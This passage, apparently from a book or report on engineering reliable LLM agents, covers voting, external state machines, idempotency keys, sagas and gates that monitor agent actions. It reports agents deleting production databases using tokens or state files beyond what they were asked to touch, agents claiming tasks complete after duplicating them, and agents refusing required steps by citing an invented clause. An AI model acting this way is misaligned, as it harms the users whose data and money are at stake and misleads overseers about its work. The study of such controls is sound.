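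One remedy is to ask different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested this with programs from twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

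The effect of a correlation ρ between two voters' errors is easy to calculate. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this with 15 open models judging whether statements were true. In one set of comparisons, using probes on the models' internal values, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Correlation matters even more when the voters are more accurate. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. A correlation of 0.26 makes this about 27 times as frequent.

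Adding weaker models can also make the result worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

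It is hard to test whether errors are independent enough. To show that shared errors occur on fewer than one step in 20 million, a tester would need to run about 60 million representative steps without finding one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA likewise found that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also found the other arguments for independence too weak to take it for granted.

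### What a refund desk could vote on

A harness can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a refund amount or an order number. It is harder for a message to the customer, because two good messages rarely use the same words, and for code, because many different programs can be correct. *DIANOIA* reports that voting among five attempts raised a model's score on a test of short programs by only two percentage points. If the programs can be run, the harness can compare their outputs instead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the count then depends on that model's accuracy.

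The agents must also only propose actions when they vote. If three agents each carried out the payment step with the real payment tool, the customer would get three refunds. The harness must collect the proposed payments, then make the winning payment once.

Voting is better at catching random mistakes than mistakes the replies share. If a model reads a long case history several times separately, a vote may catch a slip such as a misread date. A vote is less useful for deciding whether a jacket counts as "unused", because the model will tend to read an ambiguous policy the same way each time. And if the case history leaves out an earlier refund, every reply can wrongly agree that the shop has not paid yet.

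## Keeping the record of progress outside the model

A shop can avoid that mistake by recording refunds in a database that the agent cannot edit and having software check it before every payment. External state control applies the same approach to the whole task, so the model can change the task state only by proposing an action that the software accepts and carries out.

### The refund as a state machine

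The developer starts by listing the steps, what must be true before each one can start, and which receipt marks it as done.

| Step | Can start when | Receipt that marks it as done |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The case is open | A customer record that matches the login |
| Find the order | The case has a customer | An order record that belongs to this customer |
| Check the policy | The case has an order | The result of the check, stored with the date and price it used |
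| Get approval above the limit | The policy allows the refund and the amount is over 100 dollars | An entry in the approval system for this order and amount |
| Pay once | The policy allows the refund, any necessary approval exists, and this refund has no payment yet | The payment provider's own record of the refund |
| Record the payment | The provider's record exists | An entry in the accounts with the provider's reference number |
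| Notify the customer | The entry in the accounts exists | The mail server's record of the message |

Suppose the model has checked the policy and proposes a refund of 140 dollars. The case is still "awaiting approval", so the software rejects the proposal and tells the model what is missing. Once the manager's approval is in the approval system, the state changes to "approved" and the software accepts the same proposal. The software calls the payment provider itself, then looks up the refund in the provider's records before it moves the case to "paid". If the model writes before then that it has paid the refund, the state doesn't change.

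*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes a harness called Praxa that divides a step like the payment into more stages. An action starts as "proposed" and becomes "admitted" if it meets seven conditions, including a known user, sufficient permissions, any necessary approval and enough budget. Once the software sends it, the action is "dispatched", and it then becomes "verified", "failed" or "uncertain". "Uncertain" covers cases such as a timeout, when nobody knows yet whether the payment went through. A reply confirming that the provider received the request does not make the action "verified", because the payment could still fail.

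This design prevents the agent from skipping or reordering steps, such as by making a payment before approval. The guarantee holds only if the developer listed the right prerequisites, the receipts are accurate, and the agent has no other way to reach the payment provider. To meet the last condition, Praxa keeps the provider's credentials in a separate component that the model cannot read.

A customer of the hosting company Railway temporarily lost a production database when an agent deleted it. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command to Railway's programming interface. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the database and now applies the 48-hour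 delay to both.

State control does not make an agent better at the work inside each step. In a pilot by Creadore on 12 command-line tasks, the agent passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without an extra layer for planning, checking and recovery. It used 51% more output tokens with the layer. The pilot did not test whether Praxa blocks unauthorised actions. Praxa passed all 1,027 of its own unit tests, but these show only that the code follows its rules in the cases its developer thought of.

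### Resuming after a crash

A refund can take days if the manager is away, and a server may restart in the meantime. Workflow engines, which companies used for long business processes well before language models, handle this through durable execution, which means they write the result of every step to a permanent log. After a crash, the engine replays the procedure from the beginning, using the logged results instead of repeating the steps that produced them. When a model chooses the steps, the engine has to log the model's replies too, because the model might answer differently the second time.

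The same log makes it easy to pause for approval. The engine saves the case, stops using computing time, and continues when the manager's decision arrives. This prevents an agent from going ahead without approval after a long wait, or because the request dropped out of its context. The safeguard works only if the software does exactly what the manager approved. Praxa therefore ties each approval to the precise action, including its order number and amount, and not to the agent's description of it.

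Replay guarantees that the engine will not repeat or lose a logged step, as long as the log survives. But the server could crash after the provider has paid a refund but before the engine records the payment. The log then shows the refund as unpaid, so the engine pays it again during replay. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that existing systems handle such outside actions through additional mechanisms, such as making the action safe to repeat or providing a way to reverse it.

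### Why checking first does not prevent double payment

Software usually makes a payment request safe to repeat by attaching a unique key, called an idempotency key. The provider pays at most once per key and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The engine can therefore resend the request until it gets an answer.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether a careful agent can manage without a key by looking for an existing payment before it tries again. The study ran nine recent models in LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and social media. Some requests timed out or returned errors, and a hidden record showed what had happened. Each task told the agent to do everything exactly once.

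When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. The strongest models checked first and found the completed action. But they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of delayed requests unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose a refund request times out. Either the network has lost it, or it will arrive in ten minutes. An agent that checks after one minute sees a timeout and no refund in both cases. To get the refund paid in the first case, it has to resend the request at some point, say after five minutes. It will then do the same in the second case, and the customer will get the money twice. A more capable model cannot avoid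 this, because the information it needs does not exist yet when it has to decide. In simulations with delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour per run worked less well than keys.

When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried. Software that attaches the keys itself prevents both mistakes, and 99% of runs that used it completed the task without duplicates. Li introduced the network faults deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often duplicates occur in practice. The model's own account is a poor record of progress, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

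*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. If two equal partial refunds are due on an order within the same time window, both would have the same key, and the provider would pay only one. If the software recalculates the key after a crash, the time may have moved into the next window, and the provider would treat the retry as a new payment. Using a refund number that the state machine assigns once as the key avoids both problems.

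The guarantee also assumes that the provider honours keys and stores them for longer than any retry could take. Many services do not accept keys, including email in LIMBO, where the sent folder takes two minutes to update. A refund desk may therefore have to accept that a customer occasionally gets the same message twice.

### Reversing a step

Sometimes a later step fails permanently after earlier ones have taken effect. To handle this, engineers use a saga, which divides a long process into small steps and gives each one a compensating action that undoes its effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that workflow engines such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda support sagas directly.

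A saga prevents a failed task from staying half finished, provided that every completed step can be reversed and the reversal works. Some steps of a refund are easier to reverse than others. The shop can cancel a wrong entry in its accounts with a correcting entry. It can ask a customer to return money, but may not get it. It can't take back a message the customer has read, only send another. In the five-plane design, developers therefore sort actions in advance into those they can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and actions in the last group require explicit permission. Even a successful reversal may come too late to prevent harm. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

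Developers also have to decide whether a model should help reverse actions. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the original inputs and outputs of every action so that the system can work out what to undo. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM still relies on a model to find the inputs for the compensating action, and the model could invent them. Few agent systems can undo actions at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

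### Who writes the state machine

In early systems, developers wrote the state machine by hand, mainly to get better answers from weak models. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to answering questions by querying a database. Its state machine had the model look at the tables, write a query and verify the result, with a separate state for errors. Code chose most of the transitions between states by checking, for example, whether the database had returned an error message.

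GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly with ReAct, a standard method in which one prompt covers the whole task and the model alternates between reasoning and acting. StateFlow raised this to 64% at about a fifth of the cost, because each state needed only a short prompt. Putting StateFlow's improved procedure into the ReAct prompt raised the score to 58%, so about half of the gain came from the procedure itself. With GPT-4, the same change to the prompt lowered the score from 60% to 58%, while StateFlow raised it to 69%.

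Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, used state machines that can contain smaller state machines. For questions about how many objects a scene contains, the model listed the matching objects and ordinary code counted them. State machines improved results in 12 of 15 comparisons across programming, software design and question answering. The smaller GPT and Qwen models improved in every comparison, but the larger ones improved in only three of six, and GPT-4o got slightly worse at programming and question answering. Chen and colleagues developed the state machines using small models, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

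Writing a state machine by hand takes a programmer who understands the procedure. Many companies already have procedures written in ordinary language, which a model could translate. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that turns a written procedure into steps with declared inputs and outputs. A Python program then runs the steps in order, while models still do the work within each one. Agents solved an average of 84% of cases with the compiled version and 56% with the original text, in a test of 488 cases from 11 procedures, including customer service and medical referrals.

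The translation can introduce errors of its own. One medical procedure required a referral from a qualified source, but the compiled version checked only whether a referral existed. Another typical error is using information that may be missing. A procedure may fetch medical records only for high-risk patients but use every patient's record in a later step. A conventional program can detect this second error by tracing each path through the workflow.

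To catch errors of meaning like the first, ARTIC makes up test cases and has a model work through each one twice, once with the original text and once with the compiled version. A referral from an unqualified person produced two different results, which revealed the missing condition. Without its checks for faithful translation, the share of cases ARTIC solved fell by 16 percentage points. Two earlier compilers that Xu and colleagues tested did much worse, averaging 32% and 0%.

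A compiled procedure also gives more consistent results. On the medical cases, the chance of solving a case ten times out of ten was about 72% with the compiled version and 16% with the text. But if the translation is wrong, every run repeats the mistake. In a warehouse inspection procedure, each of the three models that ran the compiled version solved 50% of cases, although one, Qwen3-235B, had solved 80% from the text. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the judgement that this procedure requires, but Qwen3-235B's result suggests that the compiled version also lost something useful.

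ARTIC typically compiled a procedure into a state machine in under five minutes and for less than three dollars, so a first draft is now inexpensive. A shop would still want someone who knows its refund policy to review the draft, because ARTIC's checks also rely on models.

### Giving the model only the current state

Once software holds the task state, the model no longer needs the full history of its work. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used this to keep an agent's context short while it built engineering simulations, such as one that calculates the stress in a loaded part. The agent moves between three main states, in which it writes the commands for a step, checks the result, and makes corrections if necessary. At each change of state, the harness discards the conversation and starts a new one with the current state, the plan for the step, and a list of what the simulation contains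 so far. The agent can still open files that record earlier attempts.

Over 18 runs, each new context started at about 11,000 tokens and none grew beyond 55,000, even though the longest run took 1,144 calls to the model. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the right answer in 16 of the runs. The resets probably helped, because errors and length in the context both reduce accuracy. But Lei and colleagues did not run the agent without resets, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A stronger model, acting as a supervising engineer, also corrected the agent's work 27 times.

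Both failed runs involved faults that had passed verification. In one, two steps used different units. The agent noticed only when the simulation was nearly complete, and then damaged the simulation while trying to repair it. In the other, the answer had the right magnitude but the wrong sign. How strict a state machine is depends on the receipts it requires. MarkovSim's state machine prevents the agent from skipping verification, but the agent itself decides whether a step has passed.

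### A database deleted through the wrong record

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, along with the rest of its live systems. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a second website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud systems according to a written configuration, and keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. To save 5 to 10 dollars a month, he put both sites in the same setup, against the agent's advice.

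The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create new ones. Grigorev stopped this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied over the old Terraform files so the agent could compare. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let it continue.

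The command deleted two and a half years of course data and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that customers could not see and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident and traced it to the setup mistake on the new computer.

Terraform's state file is a record of progress outside the model, and Terraform followed it correctly. The weakness was that the agent could replace the file. If write access had been limited to the software, the old list would not have become the current one. Grigorev has since moved the file to shared online storage, which would also have prevented the duplicates that started the trouble.

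A gate that blocked the deletion of live systems would have stopped the command even though the record was wrong. Grigorev has now switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, but anyone with sufficient access can switch it off, so it reliably stops an agent only if the agent lacks that access. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones after its agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

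A pause for approval alone might not have helped. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that the agent's permission prompts were off, but Grigorev had read the plan to delete everything through Terraform and did not object. If approval had been tied to the exact list of systems to be deleted, that list would have included the course database. Grigorev now reviews every such list and runs the commands personally.

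Replay and unique keys would have made no difference, because the command ran only once. A compensating action would have limited the damage, but the backups it depended on disappeared with the database. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic job restores the latest backup and queries it to check that it works.

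## Whether to show the model the rules, instruct it or block it

An accurate record outside the model prevents mistakes only if it affects what the agent does. The harness can show the agent the record, tell it what the record means for the current request, or refuse any action that conflicts with it. Most studies test a complete system that uses one of these methods, so they cannot show how much the method contributes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared the methods by keeping the model, the rules and the tasks the same and changing only how the task state reached the agent.

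### Projects with traps

In each run, the agent manages an equipment purchase for a user. A brief lists the steps, such as sending a request for quotes and placing the main order, and which must come before others. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of some others. The agent should carry out a step only when the user asks for it, only if its prerequisites are complete, and only once unless the user explicitly orders a repeat.

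Every run contains the same traps. The user twice asks for a step too early, twice mentions a finished step as if it were new, and once asks about the cancelled step. The user also gives one real order to redo a finished step, so an agent that refuses every repeat fails too.

A run fails if the agent misses a step, repeats one or does one too early. Each step has a code that appears only in the brief, and each request comes with a new work order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing both, which a program checks. The code identifies the step, and the number shows that the agent has carried it out again instead of copying an old line.

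Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** the harness adds an accurate list of all steps and their status to every message.
- **Instruction:** software works out which step the user means and adds one line, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not redo it.
- **Gate:** the agent gets the same instruction, and software also refuses any step that is cancelled, blocked, or already done without an order to repeat it.

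The checklist comes from the test program's data, so it is always right. For the instruction and the gate, the model under test first turns the brief into a state machine, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. The same model matches each message to a step. The state machine marks a step as done only when the agent has written a valid line for it, which serves as the receipt.

The table gives the share of runs without errors, based on 128 runs per figure. The 15-step projects have more prerequisites per step.

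| Condition | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% | 80% | 63% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 59% | 80% | 88% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 87% | 88% | 95% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of requests correctly in the ten-step projects, but each run has 16 requests, so most runs still failed. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B did worse in the first three conditions but equally well behind the gate, which does not depend on the model following the rules. Even a trivial program that carried out every request would succeed in 99% of runs behind this gate, so the gate's score reflects the accuracy of the state machine more than the ability of the agent.

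The scoring exaggerates some of the differences. The agent sometimes refused a step correctly but quoted the step's code and work order number in the refusal, which the main scoring counts as doing the step. When Zhang and colleagues left out such cases, the four results for Qwen3-235B on ten steps became 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the difference between the instruction and the gate was no longer statistically significant.

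Another version of the test avoids this ambiguity, because the agent carries out steps by calling tools that write to files. There, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34%, 62%, 96% and 98% of 50 runs. The gate blocked no calls, so the instruction had already prevented the violations.

### Repeating a step that the checklist marks as done

In one ten-step run, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at the 15th message. At the 20th, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order number, but didn't ask it to redo anything. The agent should have replied that it already had the certificate.

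With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated the step. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and repeated it anyway. When told not to redo the step, it confirmed the earlier work and did nothing more. It also complied in the run with the gate, so the gate had nothing to block.

To find out why models make this mistake, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 such moments in the transcript runs. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time, and had the model reply again.

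| Change | Replies that repeated the finished step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Instruction added to the user's message | 1% |
| Instruction added to the system prompt instead | 9% |
| The agent's own earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| The agent's own earlier receipt deleted | 79% |

In most of the repeats, the reply never mentioned that the step was already done. The model checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead. It seems to have relied mainly on its own earlier receipts to recognise finished work, which would explain why a list from elsewhere helped less than a direct instruction.

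The same habit may explain why the agent did better with an unchecked record than with an accurate one. It completed 70% of ten-step runs without an error when it kept its own list of finished steps, compared with 55% with the checklist. Its own list did not reliably stop it from repeating steps either, since nearly all the remaining repeats were of steps the list already marked as done.

### Reasoning, and a rule stated plainly

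Reasoning before each reply narrowed the differences, as the table of results shows. With ten steps, Qwen3-235B reached 80% from the transcript alone. The instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly at either length.

Reasoning helped this much only because the brief stated that each step is performed once. In an earlier version without that sentence, Qwen3-235B succeeded from the transcript in 29% of ten-step runs with reasoning and 27% without reasoning. Part of the problem was the incomplete brief, since many people would also take a new request with a new work order number as a new order unless told otherwise.

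With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more capable model, succeeded in 16 of 32 runs from the transcript when the rule was missing, and in all 32 when the brief stated it. One sentence in the prompt thus did for this model what a gate did for weaker ones. This supports the view that better models will make such controls unnecessary, although 32 successes in 32 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. Without reasoning, it succeeded in only 11 of 32 runs even with the rule.

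### When the gate's information is wrong

A gate relies on its own record instead of the model's obedience. Zhang and colleagues tested this by damaging the record during 15-step runs, randomly changing whether steps were marked as done and deleting prerequisites. The success rate with the gate fell from 98% to 72% at an average of 0.8 errors per run, to 41% at two, and to 6% at 6.5.

False "done" marks did the most harm. In runs with only one error, a false mark spoiled all 12 runs it affected, while a deleted prerequisite spoiled none of 16. The false mark led to an instruction that the work was already complete, so the agent skipped it. The harness can repair most of this damage if it keeps a separate log of receipts that nothing overwrites. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from that log would have restored the right decision at 263 of 269 affected points, even at the highest of these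 error rates.

Errors also occur when the software matches a message to the wrong step. In the main tests, the user's requests used standard wording, and the software matched nearly all of them correctly. When another model rephrased the requests, 2.4% of the matches were wrong. For instance, the software matched "the major equipment acquisition" to another equipment step instead of the main order. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with the instruction. The transcript and checklist results did not get significantly worse, because the agent usually understood the new wording when nothing misdirected it.

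Some requests named two allowed steps without making clear which one the user wanted. The agent should have asked, but even with the gate it carried out a step in response to 32 of 111 such requests. The gate refused neither step because both were allowed at that point. The gate also let through unrequested steps in the version with tools. When the user asked Qwen3.6-35B for a blocked step, the model sometimes did the missing prerequisites, which nobody had asked for, and then the step. Each call was legal when the model made it. Success rose from 88% to 96% when the gate also refused steps that the current request did not name.

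A refusal can also leave the user believing that a step was completed. In one set of runs, the gate refused 86 steps, and 70 of them looked finished in the conversation because the agent had already written its reply. Telling the agent about the refusal before it replied removed the problem. At a refund desk, this would keep the agent from telling a customer that the money is on its way after the gate has stopped the payment.

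### An airline's rules and a week of reminders

The purchasing test suits a gate well because the task state determines whether almost any action is right. Zhang and colleagues also tried two tests designed by other researchers. The first was the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In this part, agents book, change and cancel flights under a written policy. A model turned the policy into 16 rules that software could check against the database before every change to a booking. The agent had the full policy in its prompt in all four conditions.

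| Condition, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed correctly | Changes that broke a rule, in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant rules shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate clearly improved on the policy alone, but the differences in success rate among the gate and the other two methods are within the margin of error. Only the gate prevented every rule violation. Agents overrode some warnings under pressure from the simulated customer, in one case because the customer said a staff member had already promised a cancellation.

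The same gate made no measurable difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 73% without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of that model's runs contained a violation the rules could detect. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in changes the policy allowed. How much a gate helps therefore depends on which mistakes an agent makes, and this smaller model happened to make fewer of the kind a gate can stop.

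The rules themselves needed checking. The version in the experiment blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. When a model compiled the policy again under an earlier definition of the rules, the new version blocked ten of the 49, mainly because it enforced a stricter reading of the restrictions on cheap tickets. A company that deployed such a gate without testing it would turn away customers with valid requests.

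The second test, PM-Bench, measures whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 short scenes and has to select each task when it is due. Some tasks are triggered by an event in the scene, and others by information the agent must look up, such as the time. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed tasks and wrong selections lower it.

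Here the gate relied on a model's judgement of whether a task was due. For Qwen3.6-35B, that judgement identified only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused about 22 selections per run, including 17 correct ones. The score was 0.63 with no help, 0.55 with this gate, and 0.66 with a gate that refused only finished or cancelled tasks. A list of the tasks and the conditions they were waiting for gave the highest score, 0.72. The list also did best with Qwen3-235B, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the instruction and the two gates. All these runs used the same simulated week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other schedules.

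The list helped because PM-Bench removes finished tasks from the menu, so an agent cannot repeat them. The agent mostly needs information about what each task is waiting for, which a list can provide.

### What a gate cannot make an agent do

Even behind a mostly accurate gate, agents leave work undone. In 1,280 runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent missed 68 steps that it should have carried out. The state machine had wrongly blocked 35 of these, and the agent wrote a wrong code or number for 16. It declined the other 17, even though the instruction told it to go ahead, and in nine of these cases it cited a nonexistent clause about the project's termination. A gate cannot correct these refusals, because there is no action to block.

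Success also depends on where the instruction appears. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the user's message to the system prompt, the success rate with the gate in place fell from 98% to 66% in the ten-step runs. The gate still stopped forbidden steps, but it depended on the agent to carry out the required ones.

Computer scientists worked out this limit long before language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* described which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. According to Basin's (2012) summary, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. The monitor can therefore stop the program just before that point.

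"Never pay before approval" is a safety property, and an agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of this kind. "Every approved refund gets paid" is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. The payment could still come at any moment before the run ends, so a monitor can't detect a violation of this rule during the run.

In Schneider's setting, the monitor halts the program when it detects a violation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions. The gate in the purchasing test suppresses actions. A harness that can insert actions can enforce some rules that a gate cannot. For example, if the approval for a refund is in the records, the harness can make the payment without waiting for the model to propose it.

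Having software control an action works when the records determine what the action should be. For example, software can send 140 dollars back to the original card, but the records don't determine how to explain a partial refund to an angry customer. Some events are also outside any monitor's control. If a payment is late, a gate can refuse it, but the deadline has still passed.

### Writing "approval before payment" as a formula

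Engineers can state such rules precisely in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For a refund r that needs approval, the rule "approval before payment" is

¬pay(r) W approved(r)

The symbol ¬ means "not". W, "weak until", means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or for the whole run if it never does. The formula therefore forbids payment until there is an approval, and for the whole run if none comes. The stronger operator U, "until", would also require the approval to come eventually, which no gate can bring about.

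The rule that every approved refund gets paid is

G(approved(r) → F paid(r))

where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or at some later point".

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for rules of this kind and software that checks them while an agent works. Before each tool call, the software adds the proposed call to the list of earlier ones. If the longer list breaks a rule in a way that no later call could repair, the software can refuse the call. For a refund of 140 dollars, such a check would go as follows.

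| Proposed call | Approval before payment | Approved refunds get paid |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Not broken | Not broken |
| Pay 140 dollars | Broken for good, so the software refuses | Not affected |
| Look up the approval, which the manager has granted | Satisfied for the rest of the run | Undecided until the payment |
| Pay 140 dollars | Satisfied | Satisfied |

If the agent stopped after looking up the approval, the run would break the second rule, but the software could report this only afterwards. If the rule also required the payment within ten calls of the approval, the software could detect the violation after ten calls without a payment, but blocking the next call still would not get the customer paid.

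Small details of a rule can change what it allows. AgentLTL has a ready-made ordering rule that compares the first call to one tool with the first call to another, so a single approval would cover both refunds in a run that had two. The formula above avoids this by naming the refund. "Approved" should also refer to a receipt, not to anything the agent writes.

A model that translates a written procedure into rules can leave out a condition, as the ARTIC compiler did with the medical referrals. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such mistakes by having a model make two separate translations of part of a manual. One is a list of checks, such as which call must come before another, and the other describes which actions are possible in each state. A solver, a program that searches for cases meeting a set of logical conditions, then looks for a sequence of calls that one version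 accepts and the other rejects.

One of their examples is a hardware-buying manual that forbids ordering a monitor already in stock. If only one translation included that condition, the solver could find a sequence in which the agent orders the monitor anyway, and the disagreement would reveal the mistake. The solver would miss the mistake if both translations left the condition out. Anand and colleagues use the method to build tests for agents, but a company could check the rules of a gate in the same way.

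### Seven models under the same rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested their rules on 12 kinds of procedure, such as repeating a calculation until the total reaches a target, or treating even and odd numbers in a list differently. Correct runs needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as "tool_a", so a model had to follow the written procedure. The compliance score is the share of rules that a run satisfies, weighted by importance. Rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the weight.

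The study compared three settings. In the first, the software only scored the finished run. In the second, "block-and-warn", the software blocked a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, "soft-block", the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Each model completed 360 runs per setting.

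| Model | Scoring only | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, especially DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It slightly reduced compliance for the other two, which had started with the highest scores. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

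Soft-block produced the lowest score for three models (Elkoussy and Perez write four, but their figures show three). Ending a run prevents the agent from correcting its mistake or completing the remaining steps. In real work it can do further damage, for example if the run ends after a payment but before the agent records it. Still, soft-block gave the best result for Qwen3.5-397B, and the researchers have no general explanation of when enforcement helps.

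How closely a model followed the procedure was often a poor guide to whether it got the right answer. With scoring only, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs despite a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 but was right only 43% of the time. Whether a gate should enforce a particular order depends on why the order matters. The order in which an agent adds numbers doesn't change the sum, but a payment made before approval is a violation even if the manager later agrees.

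An agent can also satisfy a rule by avoiding the work. Another experiment required every file or function that an agent named in its answer to appear in something it had read. With a stricter prompt, more answers passed this check, but most of the additional passes were refusals, which pass because they name no files or functions.

### Training a model on the rules

The same score can be used to train a model. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 short examples. Half of the reward was for following the rules, a quarter for the right answer and a quarter for similarity to a correct run.

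On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%, and compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80. With unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23% to 62%. On the full set of procedures, they rose from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. The model had apparently learned something about following procedures in general, but it still never solved the hardest kind, which combines nested loops with branches.

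These results suggest that developers can train some compliance into a model instead of imposing it from outside. The experiment does not show how much the rules contributed, because the reward also included correct answers and similarity to a correct run. Training on rules also raises the success rate without guaranteeing compliance. The trained model's runs still broke many rules, with an average compliance of 0.775 on the full set. A company could train the model to follow the rules and also run a gate for the few where a violation would be serious.

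### Guiding an agent between its actions

A gate that checks only payments and other changes to data cannot catch mistakes in the steps between them. A telephone company's agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then check whether the fault is gone. If it skips the diagnosis, it may never take an action that the gate checks. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the verifier runs before every action at which the agent could first depart from that procedure.

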